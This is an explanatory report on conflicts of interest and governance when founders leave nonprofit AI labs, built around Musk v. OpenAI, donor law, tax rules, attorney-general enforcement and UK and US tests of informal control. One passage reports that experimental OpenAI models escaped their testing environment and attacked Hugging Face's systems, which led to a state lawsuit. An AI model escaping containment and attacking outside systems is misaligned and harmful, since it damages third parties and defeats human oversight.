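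Courts protect less information than many confidentiality clauses suggest. The court in *AMN* held that an employer can't stop former staff from practising their trade merely because they use information that is confidential but not a trade secret. A court probably wouldn't protect a founder's knowledge of who the best researchers are, but it would be much more likely to protect an unpublished training method. The agreement should specifically list the main secrets the person learned, because courts have rejected claims that described secrets only in general terms.

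The law is much stricter with people who are still employed. According to Proskauer's *California Employment Law Notes* (2026), the lender Guild Mortgage alleged that a competitor spent 18 months working with several Guild employees to empty one of Guild's branches while they still worked there. Guild won nearly $11 million from the former employees in arbitration. In May 2026, a California appeal court let Guild pursue the competitor as well, holding that the employees had owed Guild an "undivided duty of loyalty".

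A departed founder can therefore offer a former colleague a job, but both could be liable if the colleague stays at the lab to organise a mass exit. That ruling concerned employees and may not cover an unpaid adviser, such as Zilis in 2018. The lab would need to put a similar duty in the adviser's contract.

### Gifts after the departure

A lab can spend an unrestricted gift on anything within its charitable purpose, but must spend a restricted gift on what the donor specified. As the judge in *Musk v. Altman* explained, a gift for an institution's general purposes doesn't create a charitable trust, while a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, does. Musk said he gave on the conditions that OpenAI stay open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI said the money was for its general purposes, and the judge found enough evidence on each side to leave the question for trial.

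A gift letter can prevent a later argument about conditions with one sentence, such as "This gift is unrestricted" or "This gift is for safety research and carries no other condition." A donor who wants a condition should also say what happens if the lab breaks it. The judge cited a donor who funded a UCLA professorship in heart and chest surgery on terms that moved the money to another California medical school if UCLA didn't comply. The donor was able to sue when UCLA failed to appoint a qualified surgeon.

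Musk gave partly through donor-advised funds, whose sponsors own the money and don't have to follow the donor's advice. In practice, this does little to reduce the donor's leverage. Neither side in Musk's case could identify a time when a fund had refused to pay OpenAI as he directed, and a donor can always decline to recommend the next grant. The lab should record who recommended each grant and make sure any restriction appears in the fund's own letter.

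A donor who pays a lab's running costs as they come due has more leverage than one who gives the same amount in advance. Musk paid an average of about $265,000 a month for OpenAI's offices over four years. If he had stopped, the lab would have had to find the money quickly or risk losing the space. A donor who has already paid for the year has nothing to withhold until the next one. A lab that accepts such support should hold the lease itself, collect a year's rent from the donor in advance and ask for six months' notice before the payments end.

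Donors can fairly ask how the lab spent their money, whether it kept to any restrictions and whether it plans to change its purpose. Someone who gave tens of millions of dollars could also reasonably expect a yearly meeting with the chair. Donors are exercising control when they approve spending in advance, pick staff, or hold back an instalment until the board makes a particular decision. Payments tied to milestones are harder to judge. A donor could reasonably wait to release the second half of a safety grant until the lab publishes the promised research, provided both sides agreed to that at the start, but adding a new condition halfway through puts pressure on the lab.

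Under federal tax regulations, special treatment is weaker evidence that a donor has substantial influence over a charity if the charity offers it to everyone who makes a comparable gift in a broad appeal. A lab can apply a similar test before sending a document to a departed founder by asking whether it would send the same document to another donor who had given as much.

### When the lab pays the person who left

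Section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes insiders whom a charity overpays. Under the eCFR's *§ 53.4958-3 Definition of disqualified person*, anyone who had a vote on the board or ran the charity or its finances in the five years before the deal is automatically an insider. So are insiders' close relatives and companies in which insiders hold more than 35% of the votes. For most other people, the IRS weighs the facts, and two signs of influence are founding the organisation and giving substantially to it in the current tax year or the four before. Musk was therefore automatically an insider until early 2023, and his role as a founder would still count towards influence today.

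The tax applies to public charities but not to private foundations, which have separate rules, or to ordinary companies, so Anthropic could overpay a departed founder without triggering it. A charity can't avoid the tax by paying through a business it controls, so a payment from OpenAI's for-profit arm could trigger it.

Suppose a co-founder leaves the board of a charity that runs an AI lab, and two years later the charity pays her $500,000 for a year's advice. Similar advice would cost $200,000 elsewhere, so the excess benefit is $300,000. The table uses the rates in the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* and assumes 4% interest for one year.

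| Who owes it | Calculation | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founder, first tax | 25% of $300,000 | $75,000 |
| Founder, repayment to the charity | $300,000 plus $12,000 interest | $312,000 |
| Founder, second tax if she repays nothing in time | 200% of $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Directors and officers who knowingly approved it | 10% of $300,000 is $30,000, but the cap is $20,000 | $20,000 between them |

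If she repays on time, she keeps $113,000 of the $500,000 fee, before income tax. If she never repays, the two taxes total $675,000. She has to repay before the IRS formally assesses the first tax or sends a notice that she owes it, though repaying within a further 90-day correction period can still cancel the second tax.

The managers owe the tax only if they knew the deal was excessive and took part wilfully, without reasonable cause. Directors who opposed the deal don't owe it, and those who gave a lawyer or accountant all the facts and relied on a reasoned written opinion usually don't either. Together, the managers owe at most $20,000 per deal, even if the excess is $30 million, so the tax is a weak deterrent for a board that wants to please a founder. Some copies of the regulations, including Missouri Southern State University's *Reg. 53.4958-1 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*,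 still show an older cap of $10,000.

The founder might say that the extra $300,000 made up for years of unpaid work. The IRS manual section *7.27.30 Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions* lets examiners count earlier services when they judge whether pay is reasonable. But the charity must have documented, when it paid her, that it meant the money as compensation.

The charity needs advance approval from directors without a conflict to gain the legal presumption that the price was fair. Under the rule, a director has a conflict if the person being paid directs or controls the director's job. If OpenAI had wanted to pay Musk for advice in 2021, it would have had to keep Zilis out of the decision to get this protection, even though she would have passed most of the usual independence tests.

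Suppose the founder charges nothing, and the chief executive sends her the draft terms of every funding round. She receives no payment, so the IRS would normally have no excess benefit to tax, even if she were funding a competitor. A free licence to the lab's software might be different, because it is property with a market value. Section 4958 is a good check on inflated consulting fees, but it would have done almost nothing to stop the flow of information to Musk.

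### The case for keeping some ties

Cutting off a founder completely has drawbacks. Musk gave OpenAI just under $10 million after he resigned, when the lab was still looking for its first large investors. Founders also remember why a lab made its early promises, which can help new directors decide whether a proposed change would break those promises. A few have technical knowledge that the lab would struggle to find in a new hire.

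A former insider, such as a past donor, can also be a valuable critic, because they may be one of the few outsiders who know enough to ask awkward questions and care enough to persist. A lab should not use the departure agreement to prevent that criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report, but they had already made its claim to welcome scrutiny less credible.

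Most of these benefits don't require continuing access to secrets. A donor can use a spending report to decide whether to give again, and a founder can explain the lab's history in a few conversations during the first months after leaving. Inside knowledge helps critics, but a former director already has a good deal of it. Technical advice is the main exception, but the lab can share papers for one question at a time.

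The balance also changes as the lab grows. In 2018 OpenAI needed Musk's money and had good reason to stay on good terms with him. By early 2023 it had billions of dollars from Microsoft and he was preparing a competitor, so it had little reason left to send him anything confidential.

### Terms for a fictional departure

Joan Pell co-founded Calder Research, a California charity that trains AI models, and is leaving its board to run a robotics company. She has given Calder $12 million and covers its rent of $100,000 a month through a donor-advised fund. Her employee Sam Okoro also advises Calder one day a week. The two sides could agree to these terms, which a lawyer should check before anyone signs:

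1. **Exit.** Pell resigns in writing with effect from 1 March 2027. Calder closes her accounts that day, and she returns or deletes its papers by 8 March.
2. **Confidentiality.** Pell protects the trade secrets listed in the schedule for as long as they remain secret, and other board information for two years. She may report suspected lawbreaking or safety risks to public authorities, and may criticise Calder in public.
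3. **Advice.** Pell gives up to four hours of unpaid advice a month on robot safety until 29 February 2028. The role ends immediately if she or her company starts preparing to compete with Calder.
4. **Contact.** Calder's vice-chair handles all its business with Pell and logs what Calder sends her. The chief executive sends her nothing directly.
5. **Information.** Pell receives the same annual report as other large donors, and papers the vice-chair approves for a specific question. She does not receive fundraising terms, personnel files or results from unreleased models.
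6. **Staff.** Pell may see friends at Calder but does not ask them about its confidential work.
7. **Recruitment.** Pell may hire Calder's staff. She does not use its trade secrets to do so, or ask anyone still working there to recruit for her.
8. **Okoro.** He chooses between the two roles by 1 April 2027 and signs his own confidentiality letter. Calder gives him no confidential papers until he has left Pell's company.
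9. **Gifts.** Pell recommends that her fund pay $1.2 million in advance for a year's rent. Calder holds the lease and reports on the spending in March 2028. The gift buys no access and depends on no decision by the board.
10. **Payments.** Calder pays Pell nothing under this agreement. Directors with no tie to her must approve any later payment in advance, using evidence of what similar work costs.
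11. **Publication.** Calder announces Pell's advisory role and its end date when it announces her resignation, and updates the notice if either changes.

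## Enforcing the rules from outside the lab

Disclosure, recusal and exit terms work only if a board is willing to use them. When directors ignore a conflict or benefit from it, someone outside has to enforce the rules. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders to do this, so the job falls mainly to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and occasionally to a donor who can afford a lawsuit.

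### What an attorney general can do

OpenAI is a Delaware charity based in California, so both states oversee it. California's attorney general supervises charities from other states if they do business or hold assets in California, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

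An attorney general can demand documents, object to a transaction, negotiate, or ask a court to remove directors or order money returned to the charity, but usually can't dismiss a director or cancel a deal without a court. The office has the most leverage when a lab needs to close a deal without a legal challenge, as OpenAI did in 2025.

OpenAI originally proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. OpenAI dropped the plan the next year after pressure from Jennings and California's Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. The department has an interest in taking credit, and Musk's lawsuit and a campaign by critics also put pressure on OpenAI to drop the plan. Even so, this is better evidence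 that outsiders changed a lab's decision than anything in Musk's private messages, because both states could have sued and OpenAI publicly reversed itself.

### The conditions on OpenAI's board

California set out its terms in a signed 28-clause agreement that neither side can end alone. Delaware announced similar terms. The table covers the clauses on the two boards and the safety committee, using California's numbering. The last column draws on Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026) and on the OpenAI Report Card (2026), a review by campaigners who think the restructuring was a mistake.

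| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | What outsiders know about compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Only the Foundation appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, while it holds its special shares | In place; the Foundation decides whether to give the shares up |
| 8 | The company's directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | Outsiders can't check this |
| 9 and 11 | The Foundation's safety committee has an effective right to approve the company's safety and security actions, and can halt a release | The committee has formally asked for two delays |
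| 10 | The committee's chair is not a company director, but attends the company's board meetings and receives its papers | Zico Kolter has this role |
| 14 | Within a year, one more director serves only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 |
| 15 | Most of the company's directors are independent | OpenAI has not published the standard it uses |
| 16 | "Robust" conflict-of-interest policies, and audit, pay and nominating committees with only independent members | The critics have asked OpenAI to publish the committees' membership |
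| 21 | Directors on both boards take yearly training on their duties to each | No public record |

Clause 15 matters most for a director with ties to a departed founder. A company director counts as independent only if they are not an employee or manager and the company's board finds that they have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". Because that wording isn't limited to relationships with OpenAI, it could disqualify a director who works for Musk, even though the stock exchanges' bright-line tests would not.

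But the company's directors apply this standard to one another and don't have to publish their reasons. The agreement also sets no independence requirement for the Foundation's board, which chooses the company's directors, so a departed founder's employee could vote there without breaching clause 15.

The critics have found several ties that would test the standard. Not For Private Gain points out that the two bankers who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Report Card adds that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. Adam D'Angelo, like Altman and Brockman, has owned shares in Cerebras, which signed a large contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. None of these ties necessarily breaches clause 15, which requires only a majority of independent directors,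 but outsiders cannot tell how the board treated them without knowing its reasons.

OpenAI met the deadline in clause 14 with seven weeks to spare. California's version of the clause requires "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, that could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. Delaware's version omits the word "current". The OpenAI Report Card accepts that his appointment met the condition, but objects that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

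That is a fair criticism of the condition itself. Two directors can't outvote nine, so separating them from the company's board matters mainly for their work on the safety committee. The training in clause 21 seems unlikely to compensate for this weakness, particularly because the company's chief compliance officer helps to teach it.

Some evidence suggests that the safety committee uses its power. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and that its questions had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. He was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models he meant or how long the delays lasted.

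A harder test came in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face's computer systems. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. It isn't clear whether anyone told the committee before the attack. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people for grantmaking.

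The Foundation can fix this without asking the attorneys general for anything. Clause 13 obliges the company to lend the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. Borrowed employees would still depend on the company for their careers, so the committee should have at least a few staff of its own.

The agreement doesn't mention former directors, past donors or leaks. The attorneys general were protecting the charity's control and its share of the money, and a founder who had left seven years earlier was probably not a high priority. If California wanted to address this kind of tie, its best starting point would be clause 16, under which it could argue that a conflict-of-interest policy isn't "robust" if it doesn't cover directors who work for a competitor's owner. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute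 about what "robust" means.

### What California has done since

The agreement entitles California to meet with members of a Foundation board committee twice a year and with the company's senior executives every quarter. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, and pay for outside experts to review the change. The two sides still ended up in court.

Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026. The inquiry covers the Hugging Face attack and other security incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He sued on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and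 the company. It alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous, and answered the subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it had shared information constructively, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

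The state brought the case under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than charity law, so it doesn't have to prove that any director was disloyal. A win would probably change how OpenAI tests and monitors models, but might leave the board as it is. The suit shows that an attorney general will take OpenAI to court a year after making a deal with it. It is much weaker evidence that an attorney general would sue over a director's friendship with a former co-chair, since that is harder to prove and less likely to alarm voters.

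Bonta agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, provided that the company's information was accurate. The agreement does not cover other transactions or lawsuits, so he could still investigate OpenAI's dealings with Helion, for example. Ten other state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's business interests before any share sale, according to the OpenAI Report Card.

### Musk's request to sue for the state

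California sometimes lets a private person, called a relator, sue over a charity's assets in the attorney general's name. Musk and Zilis asked for relator status, which would have settled whether they had a right to sue. It might also have given them much more time to sue, because section 12596 of the state's Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust.

California refused Musk's request on 14 April 2025, and OpenAI's lawyers filed the decision with the federal court the next day (*Statement of Recent Decision*, 2025). Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that the request didn't serve the public interest and that Musk seemed to want the charity's assets for himself. She added that "as a general rule, a relator has no personal stake in the relief sought" (MLex, *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI*, 2025).

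Two months earlier, the xAI-led group had bid $97.4 billion for those assets. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the bid within days, and Taylor said the lab was not for sale. Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI preserved the charity's mission and stopped its conversion, so the bid was also a way to pressure the board.

Musk's bid may have increased what the nonprofit received. OpenAI was then working out how much to compensate the nonprofit for giving up control, and press reports had put the figure at around $40 billion. A public offer of more than twice that made a low price difficult to defend. The Foundation eventually kept control and received a stake worth about $130 billion. But OpenAI's overall value had risen sharply by then, and Delaware had its own financial adviser, so we can't know how much of the increase was due to Musk. OpenAI calls the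 bid a sham and has made it part of its counterclaims against him. Musk could make the offer without an ally inside the lab, and conflict-of-interest rules for directors could not have stopped him.

California had good reason to refuse him. A competitor suing in the public's name could use the case to obtain a rival's documents or delay its fundraising. But few people without a personal stake know enough about a lab to sue it and can pay for years of litigation. Zilis, a former director, knew more than most, though she was applying alongside the owner of a rival lab. A former safety researcher who doesn't work for a competitor would be a better candidate, if someone neutral paid the lawyers.

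### Why Musk could sue as a donor

Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Musk's case against OpenAI, ruled that he could sue as a donor, so he did not need the state's permission. He had left the board years earlier, so his right to sue had to come from an interest in OpenAI's assets.

In the January 2026 order published by FindLaw, the judge started from *Holt*, a 1964 case in which the California Supreme Court decided that people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust could enforce it, as well as the attorney general. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law, now also allows the person who created the trust to enforce it. OpenAI objected that California had never adopted that addition, but the judge answered that the state's courts regularly rely on the updated version. She also found that Musk had a special interest, because he had kept a right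 to advise on how the money was used and had some evidence that he attached conditions to it.

OpenAI also argued that Musk had given the money away before the lab received it, because he donated through YC.org and donor-advised funds. It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a federal appeals court refused to let a donor sue his fund over high fees.

The judge thought Musk's case was quite different from Pinkert's. Pinkert was suing the fund over its fees, which had not taken away his right to recommend grants. Musk was suing the charity that received the grants, and he had used his right to recommend them. Musk also said he had given money for a restricted purpose, which Pinkert had not done. The judge reasoned that if giving through an intermediary always took away a donor's right to sue, only the state could enforce a large share of charitable trusts.

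Other courts don't have to follow this ruling, which concerns California law and comes from a single trial judge. It also lets donors sue to enforce the purpose of their own gift, but not to challenge a director's independence. Musk obtained evidence about OpenAI's board only because it was relevant to what had happened to his money.

### The verdict and the time limits

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims.

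The jurors didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust or whether Microsoft had helped it. Under the verdict form, they had to skip those questions if the claims were late, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. They also didn't rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct, including his recruitment of its staff, should count against him. The verdict therefore doesn't vindicate OpenAI's change of structure or settle whether Musk breached his duties as a director.

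*Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (International Business Times, 2026) gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. Musk sued in August 2024, so the first two dates correspond to time limits of three and two years. The third fits a three-year limit on the claim against Microsoft, a claim Musk added in November 2024. In general, a claim was late if Musk had discovered the problem, or should have, before the cut-off. The table compares the earliest cut-off with what he had received or could read in public.

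| Date | What Musk received or could read | Time before August 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 August 2018 | Draft terms for the for-profit arm, from Altman | 2 years 11 months |
| 6 March 2019 | Draft announcement of the for-profit arm, from Altman | 2 years 5 months |
| July 2019 | Microsoft's public announcement that it would invest $1 billion | 2 years |
| September 2020 | Press reports of Microsoft's exclusive licence, which he criticised publicly | 10 months |

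Ignoring Altman's drafts didn't pause the time limit for Musk to sue. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he couldn't have seen the full extent before 2023. That argument had some merit, because Altman's known messages to him left out important details of the change. In January the judge had thought the evidence on timing was mixed enough to need a trial.

The judge also noted in her order that people close to Musk received "intel" on OpenAI's plans. American courts usually treat what an agent learns while acting for someone as known to that person too. If Zilis was acting for Musk when she learned about OpenAI's fundraising, her knowledge could have counted as his and started the time limit for him to sue. It is unknown whether that happened, because the verdict doesn't show which evidence persuaded the jurors, and the drafts that Altman sent Musk directly might have been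 enough.

A donor who has left a board and still hears from the lab should therefore get legal advice soon after learning something worrying. They can lose the right to sue if they stay on friendly terms in the hope of more information. A full, dated account of a change in structure protects the lab much better than a reassuring summary. Musk lost to OpenAI, but his best argument came from the details Altman had left out.

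### Where the appeal stands

Musk said at once that he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Normally he would have to wait until the judge has decided the whole case, and part of it is still pending. On 19 May he asked for an early final judgment on the claims he had lost, so that he could appeal immediately. When Mondaq published its account some time after 10 August, the judge had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal.

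Some reports of an appeal confuse two cases. The case that International Business Times describes as having reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, is a separate suit in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI's staff. A lower court has dismissed that suit twice.

The original case still includes Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for harassment, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. In July the judge appointed a retired judge, R. David Proctor, to try to settle everything. She has said she doubts the antitrust claims because competition in AI is fierce, but wanted fuller arguments before deciding.

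If Musk appeals, his chances look poor. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that challenges on time limits rarely succeed because the rule is usually clear. Appeal judges also tend to defer to the trial court on what somebody knew and when. Musk would have a better chance if he found a legal mistake in how the judge explained the time limits to the jury.

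### Power without a seat in British law

Charity law and donor lawsuits deal with what the lab does. A regulator might instead want to hold the departed founder responsible. British law has two tests for people or companies that have power over an organisation without formally running it.

One is the shadow director test in section 251 of the Companies Act 2006, which asks whether the directors are "accustomed to act" on the person's directions or instructions. It excludes people who only give professional advice, such as lawyers. Besides holding shadow directors to directors' duties, a court can ban them from running companies. Three cases have done much to settle what the definition means:

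- In *Re Hydrodam (Corby)* (1994), a liquidator pursued two directors of a failed company's parent. The judge wanted proof that they had personally told the company's directors what to do, and that those directors habitually did it. Sitting on the parent's board was not enough.
- In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2001), the government wanted to ban two men who had called themselves advisers to a failed travel company. The Court of Appeal held that advice can count as a direction, and that the directors needn't be puppets. Real influence over part of the company's affairs is enough.
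- In *Ultraframe v Fielding* (2005), the judge held that a governing majority of the board must follow the person. He also accepted that lenders may insist on terms to protect their money without becoming shadow directors.

Calling Musk an adviser would not have protected him under *Deverell*. But OpenAI's directors weren't in the habit of doing what he wanted after 2018, and usually went ahead without hearing from him. Zilis also had only one vote on a board of up to nine. Even if she had followed his every instruction, he would not have met the test in *Ultraframe* unless most of her colleagues did the same. The risk is greater on a very small board, such as OpenAI's in late 2023, when two of the three directors would have been enough.

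The other test comes from merger law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, can review a deal if it gives one business "material influence" over another's policy. That influence can come from shares, board seats, money or contracts. It is enough that the business could use its influence, even if it never does or wants to.

The CMA applied this test to Microsoft and OpenAI after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. It examined Microsoft's part in his return and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers, which had recently eased. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control. The CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft's influence had risen to control, so it closed the case. It added that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns.

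The decision is useful for judging informal power because the CMA accepted that an investor with no vote on the board can still influence a lab's policy. But it had no practical effect. The CMA normally has only four months after a completed deal becomes public to refer it for a full investigation, so the deadline for acting on the influence from 2019 had passed years earlier. Musk had a similar problem in California.

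### How American law compares

Delaware has no general equivalent of the shadow director, and its rules on controlling stockholders usually don't reach a donor. The closest alternative is a claim for aiding and abetting, which means knowingly taking part in a director's breach of duty. Musk brought a similar claim against Microsoft under California law. The judge let it go to trial, where it failed because he had brought it too late.

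In Delaware, such a claim requires more than passive knowledge. In a 2024 case about the sale of the software company Mindbody, the state Supreme Court overturned a finding against the buyer, which had kept quiet even though it knew shareholders were getting incomplete information. By that standard, a founder who merely reads what a director sends him is fairly safe, but asking for it would leave him more exposed.

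The table applies these tests to two kinds of departed founder, neither of whom owns any shares.

| Test | Regularly tells the directors what to do | Only receives information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK shadow director | Covered if most of the board usually obeys | Not covered |
| UK material influence | Possibly covered, if the founder also runs a business | Not covered |
| Delaware controlling stockholder | Not covered without a right to choose most of the board | Not covered |
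| Delaware aiding and abetting | Covered if the founder knows the instructions breach a director's duty | Usually not covered, unless the founder sought the leak |
| US trade-secret law | Covered only if the founder obtains or uses a secret | Covered if it is a trade secret and the founder should know that someone broke a duty to pass it on |

The tests for informal power therefore don't cover receiving information, the conduct for which there is the best evidence in Musk's case. To act against a recipient, a lab has to rely on trade-secret law or a confidentiality agreement. Britain is somewhat stricter because its courts can also stop someone from using information they know to be confidential, even if it isn't a trade secret.

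When Zilis offered to keep passing him information, Musk told her to stay close to OpenAI, so he was more than a passive recipient. But she was an unpaid adviser in February 2018, so OpenAI would first have had to establish what duty she owed it. Sending the same message to a sitting director would create much greater legal risk for both the sender and the director.

### State laws on AI

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are aimed specifically at the largest AI developers. Both laws concentrate on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Neither requires independent directors, defines a conflict of interest, or makes labs disclose their directors' ties.

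Under SB 53, a large developer's published plan must describe the internal governance that will make sure the developer follows it. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the plan. A lab could therefore probably make a conflict-of-interest rule enforceable by putting it in the plan. For example, the lab could promise that no director with ties to a competitor will vote on whether a model is safe to release.

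Labs have little reason to volunteer for outside enforcement, because the more they promise in a legally binding document, the more the state can penalise them for. OpenAI wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53, and Not For Private Gain describes it as narrower and weaker than the lab's older safety framework.

SB 53 also contains a small information barrier. Large developers must give certain safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses a director of wrongdoing, that director doesn't receive the report. The channel covers catastrophic risks and breaches of the act, so an employee who saw a director sending fundraising plans to a former co-founder would probably have to report it some other way.
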